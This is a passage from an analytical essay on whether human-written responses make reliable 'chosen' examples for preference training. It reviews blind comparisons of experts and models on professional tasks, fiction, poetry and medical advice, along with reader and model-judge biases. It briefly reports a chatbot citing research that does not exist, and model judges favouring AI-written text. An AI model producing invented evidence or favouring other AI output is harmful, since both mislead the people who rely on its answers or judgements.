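The best model in September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of comparisons with experienced professionals. The professionals won the other 52.4%, so using human authorship to pick the better response would have been right only slightly more than half the time. For OpenAI's models, the paper also gives the share of outright wins, which sets an upper limit on the human win rate.

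| Model | Published figure | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% wins | at most 87.5% |
| o4-mini | 29.1% wins | at most 70.9% |
| o3 | 35.2% wins | at most 64.8% |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% wins | at most 61.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% wins or ties | 52.4% |

Results varied widely between tasks. Models did best on tasks that take a person less than two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as the tasks got longer. In government, retail and wholesale trade, the strongest models came close to the human experts, while in some other sectors every model did badly.

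Results also varied by file format. Claude owed much of its success to attractive documents and slides, and it led on every type of file except plain text, where GPT-5 led. The models' win rates on plain text were low, which matters because the responses in most preference pairs are plain text. In September 2025, a professional's written answer was apparently a safer choice than the overall figure of 52.4% suggests. However, the format itself may not be the reason, because the occupations that produced plain text also differed from those that produced slides or spreadsheets.

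Some human wins had little to do with expertise. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, and black squares appeared in more than half of its PDF files. The squares disappeared when the researchers told it to check its files and avoid certain characters, and made some changes to its software. The instructions raised its win rate by five percentage points. Training on authorship labels from the original outputs would have taught a model to avoid black squares, which is useful, but the prompt and software changes removed them without any training.

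The researchers also had other experts review comparisons that GPT-5 had lost. These experts most often judged its work acceptable but weaker than the human's. About 29% of ratings called it bad or catastrophic, including about 3% that called it catastrophic. In another 23%, the new expert thought GPT-5's work was better. Many of the pairs that an authorship label gets right therefore involve small differences in quality, and DPO would give them the same weight as pairs where the model's answer contains a wrong diagnosis.

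Patwardhan and colleagues gave the models detailed instructions, which real clients often don't provide. When the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out what the task required. These scores may therefore understate how well professionals answer vague requests compared with models. But a professional who knew the client would have an advantage that an outside writer hired to produce training data would lack.

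### Scores since 2025

In later results from the same test, the top model won or tied roughly 74% of comparisons with industry experts, so the experts won about 26%. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* reported that GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of comparisons, Claude Opus 4.7 80.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 67.3%. If expert graders produced these figures, a human authorship label would identify the better response in about 15% of GPT-5.5's comparisons and 33% of Gemini's. However, OpenAI doesn't state who the graders were, and it had already built an automated grader for the test, so these figures are less reliable than those from 2025.

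OpenAI left GDPval out of its launch materials for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. A similarly named test, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1*, is still in regular use. It gives models Elo ratings, which work much like the hidden scores in the Bradley–Terry model. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, ahead of Muse Wonder Full with 1857. On the usual Elo scale, a nine-point lead means winning about 51% of the time. These ratings compare the models with each other and can't be converted into a human win rate, so they don't update the figure of 52.4%.

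In professional work, then, the human-written response was the better one about half the time in 2025, and has probably been better less than half the time since. Garcia and colleagues' results for moral advice point the same way, although they come from general readers.

### What time and incentives did for the human writers

The human writers in these studies worked under very different conditions, and it is tempting to conclude that the ones who tried harder won.

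| Writers | Time and incentives | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians on a public forum | Short replies to strangers | Lost to ChatGPT in 2023 |
| Hannover drug information centre | 30–120 minutes, real patients, approval by a senior physician | Preferred to ChatGPT 3.5 in 97–100% of cases |
| HealthBench Professional physicians | Unlimited time, no patient waiting for the answer | Average score below GPT-5.4's |
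| GDPval experts | About seven hours, good pay, repeated reviews | Won 52.4% against Claude Opus 4.1 |

Both studies used early versions of ChatGPT, so differences in human effort seem to explain much of the contrast between the forum and Hannover. The forum physicians risked little by giving a thin answer. In Hannover, a colleague was going to act on the advice, and a senior physician would be the first to see any mistake. But the questions also differed. Patients' questions are often simple enough for a chatbot to answer from general knowledge, while the hospital's questions were about people taking several drugs at once.

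The HealthBench Professional physicians had unlimited time for each response, but they had less reason to use it because no patient or colleague would rely on what they wrote. They might have scored higher if their pay had depended on their rubric scores. None of these studies randomly assigned writers to different amounts of time or pay, so the size of either effect is unknown.

Experts' advantage over models has shrunk even when the experts have strong incentives to do well. GDPval gave its experts good pay, familiar tasks and several rounds of review. They won up to 87.5% of comparisons against GPT-4o, released in May 2024, but only 52.4% against Claude Opus 4.1, released about fifteen months later.

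Good human answers are also expensive. At typical wages, an expert's work on a GDPval task cost $361 on average, and having another expert review a model's attempt cost $86. A developer who pays for human work of this standard can therefore add a comparison for about a quarter more. GDPval's graders agreed with each other 71% of the time, so by the earlier formula a single grader picks the better answer in roughly 82% of pairs. The authorship label might have been as accurate as a grader for comparisons with GPT-4o, at no extra cost, but the $86 review would have been much more accurate for comparisons with Claude Opus 4.1.

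## Blind comparisons of fiction, poetry and literary prose

The outcome of a blind comparison of fiction depends heavily on the reader, because nobody can check a paragraph of fiction against a reference. Readers with professional training have usually chosen the human text, unless the model had first been fine-tuned on good books. Readers without that training have mostly been close to indifferent or have leaned towards the machine. This makes novelists and poets a less certain source of chosen responses than people might expect, although the formatting errors that decided many comparisons of professional work matter little in a short story.

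### Imitating fifty authors

The most careful test comes from Chakrabarty and colleagues, who studied models trained on copyrighted books. They hired 28 writers from leading American master's programmes in creative writing and gave them the same assignment as three 2024 models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The assignment was to write up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 celebrated authors, such as Han Kang, Salman Rushdie or Alice Munro. The instructions contained 20 excerpts from the author's books, a description of the author's style, and a summary of a real passage to recreate. The human writers earned $75 for each piece and had no time limit.

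This produced 150 pairs of one human and one machine excerpt. Three of the 28 writers and 19 general readers judged each pair. No writer judged a pair that included their own work. The general readers came from a pool of 516 people with college degrees but no special training in writing. Both groups chose which excerpt was better written and which was closer to the author's style. For the style question, readers could also see the author's original passage.

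For the second half of the study, the researchers bought the complete works of 30 living authors and cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words. They had GPT-4o describe what happened in each passage, then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to write the passages from the descriptions. Each copy wrote one new excerpt, and readers compared it with the three human excerpts for the same author. The two halves together produced 10,920 judgements.

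The table converts the published odds ratios (in brackets) into human win rates. Each win rate is also the authorship label's accuracy if that group's judgements are taken as correct.

| | Prompted models | Models fine-tuned on the author |
|---|---|---|
| **Experts:** writing quality | 73% (0.13) | 42% (1.87) |
| **General readers:** writing quality | 43% (1.82) | 30% (5.42) |
| **Experts:** style | 71% (0.16) | 26% (8.16) |
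| **General readers:** style | 49% (1.06) | 20% (16.65) |

In the first column, experts and general readers judged the same 150 pairs differently. Always picking the human excerpt as the better one would have matched the experts' judgments nearly three-quarters of the time, and the general readers' less than half the time. In the second column, both groups preferred the machine's text, general readers by a wider margin.

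A companion report, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), counts each pair once, by majority vote. Experts preferred the human writing in 82.7% of pairs with prompted models and in 37.8% of pairs with fine-tuned models.

However, none of the 50 authors took part. The human excerpts were imitations by less experienced writers, who had to use someone else's voice and plot. This is a more usual task for a language model than for a novelist. We therefore can't tell from the study whether readers would prefer the fine-tuned model's paragraph to one by Munro or Rushdie, which a developer would need to know before labelling published fiction as the better response.

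### What fine-tuning changed

One assignment came from the end of Ottessa Moshfegh's *My Year of Rest and Relaxation*, where the narrator rewatches footage of a woman jumping from the World Trade Center. GPT-4o, given only the prompt, ended its version with "And yet, in that leap, she was eternal." The fine-tuned model wrote "I wasn't hurt. I didn't feel sad", which is much closer to the deadpan voice of Moshfegh's narrator.

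Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the experts' change of mind to the loss of habits like the first of these, and especially of clichés. To count clichés, they had Claude list candidates in each excerpt. Two of the researchers then reviewed the lists separately, and the team counted only the expressions both accepted. They compared these counts with scores from the AI detector Pangram.

Experts disliked excerpts from prompted models that Pangram scored as machine-like, but general readers did not. The odds that an expert would choose an excerpt for its quality were about 7.5 times lower at the top of Pangram's scale than at the bottom. Clichés accounted for 16.4% of the link between the detector's score and the experts' choices for prompted models, and 1.3% after fine-tuning, which is indistinguishable from zero.

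So clichés are a small part of the explanation. Even with two other features of style added, the share explained before fine-tuning was 25.4%, and the rest of what experts disliked is unidentified. Like the ratings of authenticity in the disclosure experiments, this kind of analysis can't establish a cause. A direct test would be to remove the clichés from the prompted excerpts, change nothing else, and see whether experts still preferred the human ones.

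Fine-tuning also made the text much harder to detect. Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts as machine-written and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. GPTZero, another commercial detector, flagged 91% of the prompted excerpts and none of the fine-tuned ones. There were only 30 fine-tuned excerpts, so Pangram's 3% is a single text, but Epoch AI's test of three detectors supports the result. The Decoder reports that they caught nearly all the text generated from very short prompts but missed imitations of particular authors far more often.

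The winning excerpts were screened and edited. When a fine-tuned model copied phrases from the books or left out required content, the researchers generated the excerpt again. GPT-4o then corrected grammar, awkward wording and logical inconsistencies. Without these steps, the human writers might do better than 42%.

Results also differed between authors. When all readers' judgments were pooled, the fine-tuned model beat the human imitators on quality for 28 of the 30 authors, and its lead was statistically significant for 21 of them. But general readers outnumbered experts seven to one on each pair, so the pooled figures mostly reflect general readers' taste. Fine-tuning did not improve quality over prompting for six authors. Across authors, the change ranged from a loss of 14 percentage points to a gain of 46.

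The amount of text available for an author made no visible difference, even though Tony Tulathimutte's model was trained on two books and Haruki Murakami's on 22. The median cost of training a model and generating 100,000 words with it was $81, slightly more than the price of one human excerpt.

### How much readers agree

A win rate near half can mean that the texts are equally good, or that readers disagree about which is better. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured agreement with *kappa*, which corrects for agreement that would arise by luck:

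$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is how often two readers of the same pair agreed, and $P_e$ is how often they would have agreed by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means they agreed no more often than expected by chance.

Experts agreed with each other about the quality of the prompted excerpts more than general readers did, with a kappa of 0.41 compared with 0.08. Given how often each group chose the human text, these values correspond to two experts agreeing about 77% of the time, compared with 61% by chance, and two general readers agreeing about 55% of the time, compared with 51% by chance. General readers agreed slightly more about style than about quality, with a kappa of 0.10.

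Across thousands of judgements, general readers' slight preference for the machine's writing is still more than chance can explain, but one reader's choice barely helps predict another's. The researchers had expected this because literary taste varies, and they had removed people who rushed or who used AI to write the required explanations. Carelessness may still account for some of the disagreement. If taste accounts for most of it, no single label for these pairs, whether based on authorship or on a comparison, could match the choices of more than a small majority of general readers.

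Experts agreed more about quality after the model was fine-tuned, with kappa rising to 0.67. They could tell which excerpt they liked better even though the model's text no longer looked machine-written, and more often than not they preferred it.

### When professional authors won

Earlier experiments had given contradictory results, with some showing models ahead of human writers and others showing them far behind. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, reanalysed five collections of rated stories and argued that the readers explain much of the contradiction. For four of these collections they report how often readers favoured the machine's text. With ties left out, the human win rates are:

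| Human writers | Models | Readers | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people writing film synopses | BART-large (2020), fine-tuned | 68 business students | 42% |
| Writing students, 5 stories | 12 models available in 2023 | 10 literature students | 77% |
| The novelist Patricio Pron, 60 synopses | GPT-4 (2023) | 6 literary experts | 87% |
| *New Yorker* authors, 12 stories | GPT-3.5 (2022), GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 (2023) | 7 critics and writers | 98% |

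The bottom two rows are the best results for human authorship in the literary evidence. The experts who read Pron's synopses scored them for qualities such as originality and narrative voice, without knowing who had written which. Experts judged each of the *New Yorker* stories by answering 14 yes-or-no questions adapted from a standard test of creativity.

The 42% in the first row isn't a purely blind result, because the experiment varied what readers knew about authorship. The average in the second row covers a dozen models of very different strength. Marco and colleagues note that the best commercial models matched or beat the students in fluency and coherence, while the students did better in creativity and humour. The label would have scored below 77% against the strongest model alone.

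To explain the differences, the researchers measured 17 features of each text, such as sentence length, vocabulary, range of topics and swings in emotion. They started from the idea that reader $j$ gives text $x$ a value

$$U_j(x) = \sum_{f} w_{jf}\, x_f,$$

where $x_f$ is the amount of feature $f$ in the text and $w_{jf}$ is how much that reader cares about it. Two readers with different weights can then rank the same two stories in opposite orders without either being mistaken. In practice a simple weighted sum predicted choices less well than a more flexible statistical model, so they trained one of those for each reader and recorded which features it relied on.

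They then sorted the readers into two groups by these features, without using information about their expertise. The groups matched expertise quite well. Most general readers fell into a group for which sentence structure, vocabulary and readability mattered most, while most critics and professional writers fell into one that gave more weight to the range of themes, the rhythm of sentences and the variety of emotion. The literature students were split between the two. Experts also tended to favour stories in which neighbouring sentences were less alike, whereas a model's prose usually moves smoothly from one sentence to the next.

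This is plausible, but the data can't separate the effect of the reader from the effect of the stories. Each person judged only one collection, and all the critics judged collections that compared a professional author with a prompted model. How important a feature looks for a given reader depends partly on how much the stories in that collection happen to differ on it, so the two groups may reflect the stories as well as the people. Chakrabarty and colleagues avoided this problem by showing the same pairs to both kinds of reader, and their 30-point difference on prompted excerpts is better evidence that expertise itself matters.

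### Famous poets and general readers

If readers matter this much, even the greatest writers might lose when general readers judge. Brian Porter and Edouard Machery tested this with poetry in 2024. *Beauty Is Human* (2026), a reanalysis of part of their data, describes the design. Participants read ten poems. Five were by Chaucer, Shakespeare, Dickinson, Eliot and Lasky, and ChatGPT 3.5 wrote the other five in the styles of five different poets. Participants rated each poem on 14 qualities, such as how beautiful, moving and meaningful it was. Of these participants, 230 saw no author's name.

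The participants, who weren't experts in poetry, rated ChatGPT's poems higher for beauty and rhythm, according to *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025). Porter and Machery asked people to guess whether a human or a machine had written each poem, and 46.6% of the guesses were right, slightly below the 50% expected by chance.

Porter and Machery argue that readers liked the machine's poems because they were simpler and easier to understand, and mistook the difficulty of the human poems for machine-made incoherence. Chaucer wrote in fourteenth-century English, and Eliot is hard even for people who read poetry often. The result may therefore reflect how people respond to difficult poems without preparation, more than anything particular to machines. A comment under the journalist Max Read's essay *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?* mentions a precedent from the 1920s.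 The critic I. A. Richards gave Cambridge undergraduates poems without their authors' names, and they preferred the mediocre ones and called the difficult ones incoherent.

In the essay, Read suggests that readers first decide which text sounds human and then prefer it because they want to prefer human writing. Most people assume that a reader likes a poem first and then concludes that a human wrote it. If Read is right, guessing the source would affect ratings in much the same way as being told it. Porter and Machery's participants rated each poem before guessing its source, but that doesn't rule out Read's account. The consent page had told them the study was about perceptions of authorship, and after the first poem they knew the question was coming.

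Readers rated each poem separately, and the poems weren't paired by subject, so the study gives average scores but no win rate. It shows that general readers can rate poems by famous poets lower on average than those by a 2022 model, but not how often a label that favoured the poets would have been wrong.

A broad education in the humanities may not be enough to tell a model's poems from a human's. In *Creating a digital poet* (2026), 50 humanities students and graduates each read six poems, three by established poets and three by a model that had been through a poetry workshop. They judged the human poems to be human 54% of the time and the model's poems to be human 52% of the time. The researchers did not ask which poems were better, and they had chosen the model's 18 poems from a larger set, partly to avoid near-duplicates.

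### Moravia in an Italian library

Farrell (2026), in *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?*, tested complete stories on people who had come to read for pleasure. In January 2025, 20 volunteers at the public library in Mortara, a small town in northern Italy, each read three stories in random order. One was by Alberto Moravia, published in 1954, and the other two were written by ChatGPT-4o from prompts that asked for a similar plot and style. The volunteers weren't told that AI was involved, so this was a stricter blind test than most.

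| Story | Words | Average score out of 10 | First places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravia | 1,807 | 6.83 | 6 |
| ChatGPT-4o, first story | 1,626 | 7.33 | 9 |
| ChatGPT-4o, second story | 1,331 | 7.42 | 7 |

These figures cover the 18 people who rated all three stories. Moravia took 6 of the 22 first places (readers could name joint winners), or 27%, which is close to the third expected if readers chose at random among two machine stories and one human story. The gaps in average score are about half a point, while individual scores typically varied by about two. With so few readers and only one human story, the experiment can't establish that people preferred ChatGPT, but it does make it unlikely that general readers strongly prefer a celebrated author in stories of this length.

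In their comments, these readers praised the machine's stories for emotional depth and flow, and two said the stories reminded them of Cesare Pavese or Italo Calvino. Moravia's story reminded one reader of an English novelist, apparently Nick Hornby. Nobody mentioned the grammatical mistakes and English turns of phrase in ChatGPT's Italian, which Farrell's earlier participants, translators and translation students, had noticed in the same stories. Those participants had been looking for signs of AI, so their task, as well as their training, may explain why they noticed. One library visitor, a university teacher who regularly checked student work for AI, identified both machine stories and gave them a 5 and a 7.

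### The New York Times quiz

The largest comparison by far is a quiz that Kevin Roose and Stuart A. Thompson published in *The New York Times* in March 2026. It showed readers five pairs of short passages and asked which they liked better. According to Chakrabarty and colleagues, who cite the quiz to support their own findings, more than 86,000 people took part and 54% preferred the AI's writing.

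The online essay *[Hot take] Problems with AI prose* names the model as Claude Opus 4.5 and lists the split for each pair:

| Source of the human passage | Chose the human | Chose Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Cormac McCarthy, *Blood Meridian* | 50% | 50% |
| Ursula K. Le Guin, *A Wizard of Earthsea* | 51% | 49% |
| Carl Sagan, *The Demon-Haunted World* | 35% | 65% |
| Hilary Mantel, *Wolf Hall* | 56% | 44% |
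| Elizabeth Bishop, "The Fish" | 52% | 48% |

Claude's average here is 51.2%, below the reported 54%. The larger figure may count people instead of individual choices, or the two may come from different days. Either way, Claude's whole lead comes from the Sagan passage, the only science writing. On the four literary passages, the human writers won 52% of the time on average. An authorship label would have predicted people's choices slightly better than a coin toss on the literary passages, and clearly worse on the science passage.

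Even these modest figures are hard to interpret, because an AI chose the human passages. The blog post *AI or Humans?* (mleddy, 2026) quotes the quiz's description of its method, in which the AI had to "choose an existing piece of strong writing" and then write its own version. Mleddy thinks that some of the chosen samples aren't especially good, and that anyone who reads modern American poetry would recognise one of them at once. An AI may also choose passages that are easy for it to match. A fair test would leave the choice to someone with no interest in the outcome, or draw the passages at random from a list of admired books.

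Claude's versions also changed the subject. McCarthy's speech about war became a conversation about a ruined church, and Bishop's fish became a dead owl, so some readers may have chosen a passage for its subject rather than its writing. The readers had also chosen to take a newspaper quiz about AI, so they may not be typical of readers in general, even though a sample of 86,000 makes chance errors tiny. They knew that one passage in each pair came from a machine, so Read's suspicion that people choose whatever sounds human applies here too.

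Close reading doesn't settle which passages were better. *[Hot take] Problems with AI prose*, whose author claims no literary training, prefers the human passage every time. It argues that each sentence in the Mantel excerpt gives a reason for the one before, while Claude's passage about a man who writes ambiguous letters is a series of unsupported assertions. But a commenter calls Claude's passage "really good" because it has several layers of meaning and is about writing with several layers of meaning.

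### Longer texts

Every passage in the quiz has fewer than 100 words. FlowingData (2026) points out that isolated passages this short don't need sustained coherence, and expects longer ones to favour human writers for now. The 450-word limit in the study of imitated authors raises the same doubt about longer work. Chakrabarty and colleagues give two reasons for the limit. An excerpt is enough to show the voice a writer would have to keep up in a longer work, and the models of the time couldn't hold a plot and its themes together over thousands of words. The second reason implies that human writers might have won a comparison of whole stories or novels.

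Moravia's story shows that 1,800 words aren't enough to give a human author a clear lead with general readers. For much longer texts, the best evidence comes from translation. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), avid fiction readers compared human and machine translations of 8,000-word excerpts from published books. After reading for immersion, they preferred the human translation in 19 of 30 comparisons, which could easily be chance. In a closer reading, they preferred it in 522 of 772 judgements (68%), which is too large a difference to be chance.

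This is a rare case of readers who aren't professional critics preferring the human version. They struggled to identify the machine translation reliably, so their preference didn't come from recognizing it. The test shows that readers can prefer human prose over 25 or 30 pages, but it doesn't show how a model's own long story would compare, because both translations followed a plot that a human novelist had already worked out.

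### Choosing a label for literary writing

Human authorship is a good label for quality in literary prose when the writers are trained, the model works from a prompt alone, and experts judge the results. Under those conditions, the human text won between 73% and 98% of the time. The highest figures come from comparisons with models released in 2022 and 2023, and the lowest from comparisons with models released in 2024. The expert panels didn't judge any newer models, so a developer can't assume that human text would still win at least 73% of the time.

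If general readers are the standard, there is little evidence that human authorship reliably indicates quality at any length up to a short story, even when the human writer is McCarthy or Moravia. A developer therefore has to decide whose taste the model should serve. The same 150 pairs from trained writers would be reasonable training data for a tool meant to satisfy editors but poor data for one meant to please the general public.

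The fine-tuning result is a particular problem for using human authorship as a quality label, because developers usually apply preference training after supervised fine-tuning on good examples. The label might still be reliable if the chosen responses were the authors' own passages instead of other people's imitations, but no one has made that comparison yet.

Experts in the study charged $75 to write an excerpt and $7.50 to compare two. With prompted models, their rate of agreement implies, by the earlier formula, that one expert reading picks the better excerpt about 87% of the time. The authorship label is free and matched the experts' majority vote 82.7% of the time, so a defender of the label could reasonably skip the comparison to save money. With fine-tuned models, the comparison is worth paying for, because one expert reading would be right about 91% of the time and the label about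 38%.

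## Whether winning a blind comparison shows higher quality

Critics judge the authorship label by how often readers prefer the human response. Defenders can reply that a reader's preference is also only a proxy for quality. A reader who picks an answer because it is longer or sounds confident can mislabel a pair just as easily as a rule that always picks the human response.

The Bradley–Terry formula shows when this matters. Suppose readers give some feature $f$, such as length, more credit than it deserves. With $q$ again standing for the quality of the words, the chance that they choose the model's response is

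$$P(y_M \succ y_H) = \sigma\big(q(y_M) - q(y_H) + b\,[f(y_M) - f(y_H)]\big),$$

where $b$ measures the undeserved credit. The feature favours one side only if readers overvalue it and the human and model responses differ in it. If a model wins 60% of comparisons, the sum inside the outer brackets is about 0.41. If extra length contributed 0.5 to that sum, the model would win only 48% of comparisons against human responses as long as its own.

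Shared biases also weaken the earlier estimates of how accurate readers are. Those estimates are valid only if readers make mistakes independently, but two people who both favour long answers will make the same mistakes. Stiennon and colleagues' labellers agreed 73% of the time, which implied that each was right in 84% of pairs. If a shared bias led both to the same wrong choice in a tenth of pairs, the same agreement rate would imply that each was right in only 73% of pairs.

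Defenders of the authorship label have a point about readers' biases, but whether it supports the label depends on which features readers overvalue and whether human or model responses have more of them. Most studies of these biases compare model-written responses with each other, so they can't show how much the biases disadvantage human writers.

### Length and formatting

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on length. In the study, 51 lawyers judged answers to 30 legal tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote every answer and was instructed to make each one excellent, good or intermediate. The answers meant to be better tended to be longer, and the lawyers chose them in 66.9% of direct comparisons.

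Some of the lawyers then judged 300 pairs in which the researchers had regenerated the weaker answer to reverse which one was longer. Yang and colleagues estimate that about 66% of the lawyers' preference beyond chance tracked length. If that share held throughout, the lawyers would have chosen the better of two equally long answers only about 56% of the time. The estimate assumes that being longer helps a good answer as much as being shorter hurts it. It also doesn't distinguish padding from substance, since a thorough legal answer needs extra length to cover exceptions and edge cases.

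General readers also reward length. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalysed 29,347 ratings that 1,396 people gave to answers from 21 models in late 2023. Among answers to the same prompt, one standard deviation of extra length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher on a 100-point scale, after controlling for which model wrote each answer. Later in the conversations, when both answers came from the same model, the difference was 1.84 points. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) reports that people rated longer responses higher both when they read them and when they heard them read aloud, though the effect was stronger in text.

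Readers don't always choose the longer response. Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained reward models on Anthropic's public preference data in *Preference learning in shades of gray* and found that length had only a weak effect on its own, as did the three other features they measured. The hospital evaluators in Hannover nearly always preferred answers less than half as long as ChatGPT's.

Length therefore supports the defenders' argument mainly where the human text is much shorter, as with the forum physicians' 52-word replies. It explains little of why the Reddit summaries lost, since they still lost about 65% of the time after Stiennon and colleagues corrected for length. Moravia's loss can't be explained this way, because his story was longer than both of ChatGPT's.

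Formatting has a smaller effect. In Chen, Zheng and Zhu's analysis, one standard deviation more lists and headings was associated with 1.93 extra points, and readers found such answers more helpful. Formatting seems to affect model judges more. *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes a test on 30 pairs that differed in their use of markdown, the marks that produce headings, bold text and lists. Four of five model judges chose the markdown version 17 to 40 percentage points more often than two human readers did. One of those readers was the paper's first author, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

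This favours the critics more than the defenders. When a list makes instructions easier to follow, readers are right to reward it. When the list is only decoration, a developer can remove the formatting from both texts and still compare them. Formatting can also count against the model, as it did when GPT-5 filled its PDF files with black squares.

### Ease of reading

Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, had 115 people rate short stories without knowing who wrote them. Half of the 200 stories came from Reddit's WritingPrompts forum, and five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the rest. The researchers measured how predictable each story's wording was to a small language model. Readers gave slightly lower ratings to less predictable stories on almost every quality. The strongest correlation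 was −0.23, for how well the story achieved its aim.

Even that is uncertain, because many readers may have judged a machine's wording of the human stories. Readers could choose English or Italian, and 105 of the 115 were native Italian speakers. A Gemini model had translated the human stories into Italian.

Being easy to read is part of what makes a dosage instruction good, but it may not be part of what makes a poem good. For poems, the bias helps both the defenders and those who think authorship matters in itself. A reader who knows that Eliot wrote a difficult poem has a reason to keep working at it, while a reader without the name may give up and call it incoherent.

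Tutone and colleagues' readers also rated the models' stories slightly higher for authenticity, defined as a genuine and personal voice (3.50 versus 3.27 out of 5). In Raj and colleagues' experiments, readers who believed AI had written a text found it less authentic. Anyone who wants a real person behind the voice can reasonably object that blind ratings don't measure authenticity in that sense.

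### Confidence and agreement

Exact figures, like those in the answer about commuting in Southampton, can make an answer sound well informed even if the model invented them. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website where people compare models, warns that longer and more confident answers may beat others with equally good information, but it does not measure this effect.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu measured two kinds of unconfident language. Refusals and reminders that the writer is an AI were associated with 2.14 fewer points, but ordinary words of caution made almost no difference. They also cite a 2024 study by Hosking and colleagues in which people judged assertive answers to be more factual than they were. That finding supports the label's defenders when the human writer is an expert who admits uncertainty and the model is less careful.

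Readers may also favour answers that agree with them. The people in Chen, Zheng and Zhu's data rated seven qualities twice, first for how much each mattered in an AI, before their conversations, and later as reasons for choosing an answer. Reflecting their values or cultural perspectives averaged 54 out of 100 beforehand, the lowest of the seven, and 67 as a reason for their choices. It was the only quality they rated higher the second time.

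The increase may partly reflect the subject matter, since about 60% of the conversations concerned values or controversial topics. People could also mark the reason as not applicable, which removes some of the cases where it mattered least. Still, a preference for agreement probably favours models, because developers train them on what people like, while a stranger on a forum is freer to tell someone they are wrong. So this bias also supports the defenders' case, at least on questions where the honest answer is unwelcome.

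### Errors the reader can't see

Readers can also reward a mistake they haven't noticed. Cun, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing*, asked 129 students in China to rate the logic of two short argumentative texts about family education and critical thinking. Both texts came from versions of the same student's paper, one written by the student and the other by a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu. The chatbot's text was clearly structured but cited research that did not exist.

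The 33 students who scored the chatbot's text higher tended to praise its concrete evidence, believing the invented research was real. Another 70 students scored the human text higher, and 26 scored the two equally. Those who preferred the human text often mistook its smooth, lively prose for sound reasoning, although it wandered off the subject and argued poorly.

Eighty of the students had first heard a half-hour lecture on logical argument. They scored the human text lower on average than the other students did (3.78 against 4.20 out of 5) but rated the chatbot's text about the same. The students were not randomly assigned to the lecture, so it may not have caused the difference.

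The study is too weak to show how often readers miss invented evidence. It used one pair of texts, always shown in the same order, and the students came from the researchers' own classes. About 90% of them recognised the chatbot's text, so for most of them the comparison wasn't blind. In a second survey, students with a higher opinion of AI's logical abilities tended to score the chatbot's text more favourably, which suggests that their scores partly reflected their opinion of AI in general.

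Medical answers give more reason for concern. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports that the clinical answers that won pairwise comparisons were longer and tended to receive lower ratings on the qualities most important for safety. This was true for both short and long case descriptions, although accuracy and safety failures were much more common with the long ones.

Errors that readers miss support the defenders of the human-authorship label when the human writer has checked the facts and the reader won't. In the Hannover study, ChatGPT's answers had errors far more often than the physicians' answers, and the two residents noticed fewer of these errors than the specialist did. But marking the human response as better doesn't correct for the human writer's own mistakes. If a forum poster gets a dose wrong, only the critics' remedy, a better-informed reader, will catch it.

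### Automatic judges of creative writing

Developers who can't pay readers often use reward models and model judges, which can exaggerate human biases. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of model judges, when a judge picked a winner between two responses that people had rated as tied, it chose the longer one 68.7% of the time. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that doubling the length of a medical answer was associated with a rank 1.31 places better.

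*Beyond Correctness* (2026), first released in 2025, tests whether automatic judges can recognise good writing when neither text has obvious faults. Its dataset, WritingPreferenceBench, contains 1,800 pairs of model-written texts in English and Chinese, from poems to product reviews. The researchers removed texts with factual errors or serious grammatical mistakes, and pairs with large differences in length. Trained annotators scored each text from 0 to 3 for creative quality. The researchers kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators favoured the same text and the scores differed by at least one point.

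Four reward models that directly output a score agreed with the annotators on 52.7% of pairs, and 14 model judges agreed on 53.9%. Both are close to the 50% expected from guessing. By contrast, reward models reach 95% on an established benchmark that emphasises safety violations, factual errors and failures to follow instructions.

Three reward models that write out their reasoning before deciding did better, averaging about 65% across the two languages. The best of them reached 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese. Reasoning alone doesn't explain its success, because model judges that reason before answering did no better than other model judges.

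The texts in WritingPreferenceBench are only roughly matched for length. In English, the chosen texts averaged 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, so the annotators may themselves have favoured longer texts. Their agreement is also weak evidence that the labels are reliable, because three people choosing at random between two texts will always produce a majority of at least two. Noisy labels could explain some of the judges' failures, though the best reward model's score suggests the labels follow some pattern.

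For a developer with pairs of good stories, these results strengthen the case for using authorship as a label. If the human wins 54% of pairs, the authorship label is as accurate as a model judge that is right 54% of the time, and it requires no judging. The comparison is approximate because every text in WritingPreferenceBench came from a model. When one text is human, a model judge may do worse than chance.

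### Model judges' preference for model text

In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested this with descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Models wrote new versions, and judges saw both versions of each description and chose which item to buy or recommend. GPT-4 might write better advertisements than online sellers do, so Laurito and colleagues counted a preference for its text as bias only where models preferred it more often than people did. The table shows how often each group chose GPT-4's version.

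| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% |
| Scientific papers | 61% | 78% |
| Films | 58% | 70% |

The model judges usually chose the product description that an authorship label would mark as worse. Going by their choices, the label is right for about 11% of the descriptions, compared with up to 64% going by people's choices.

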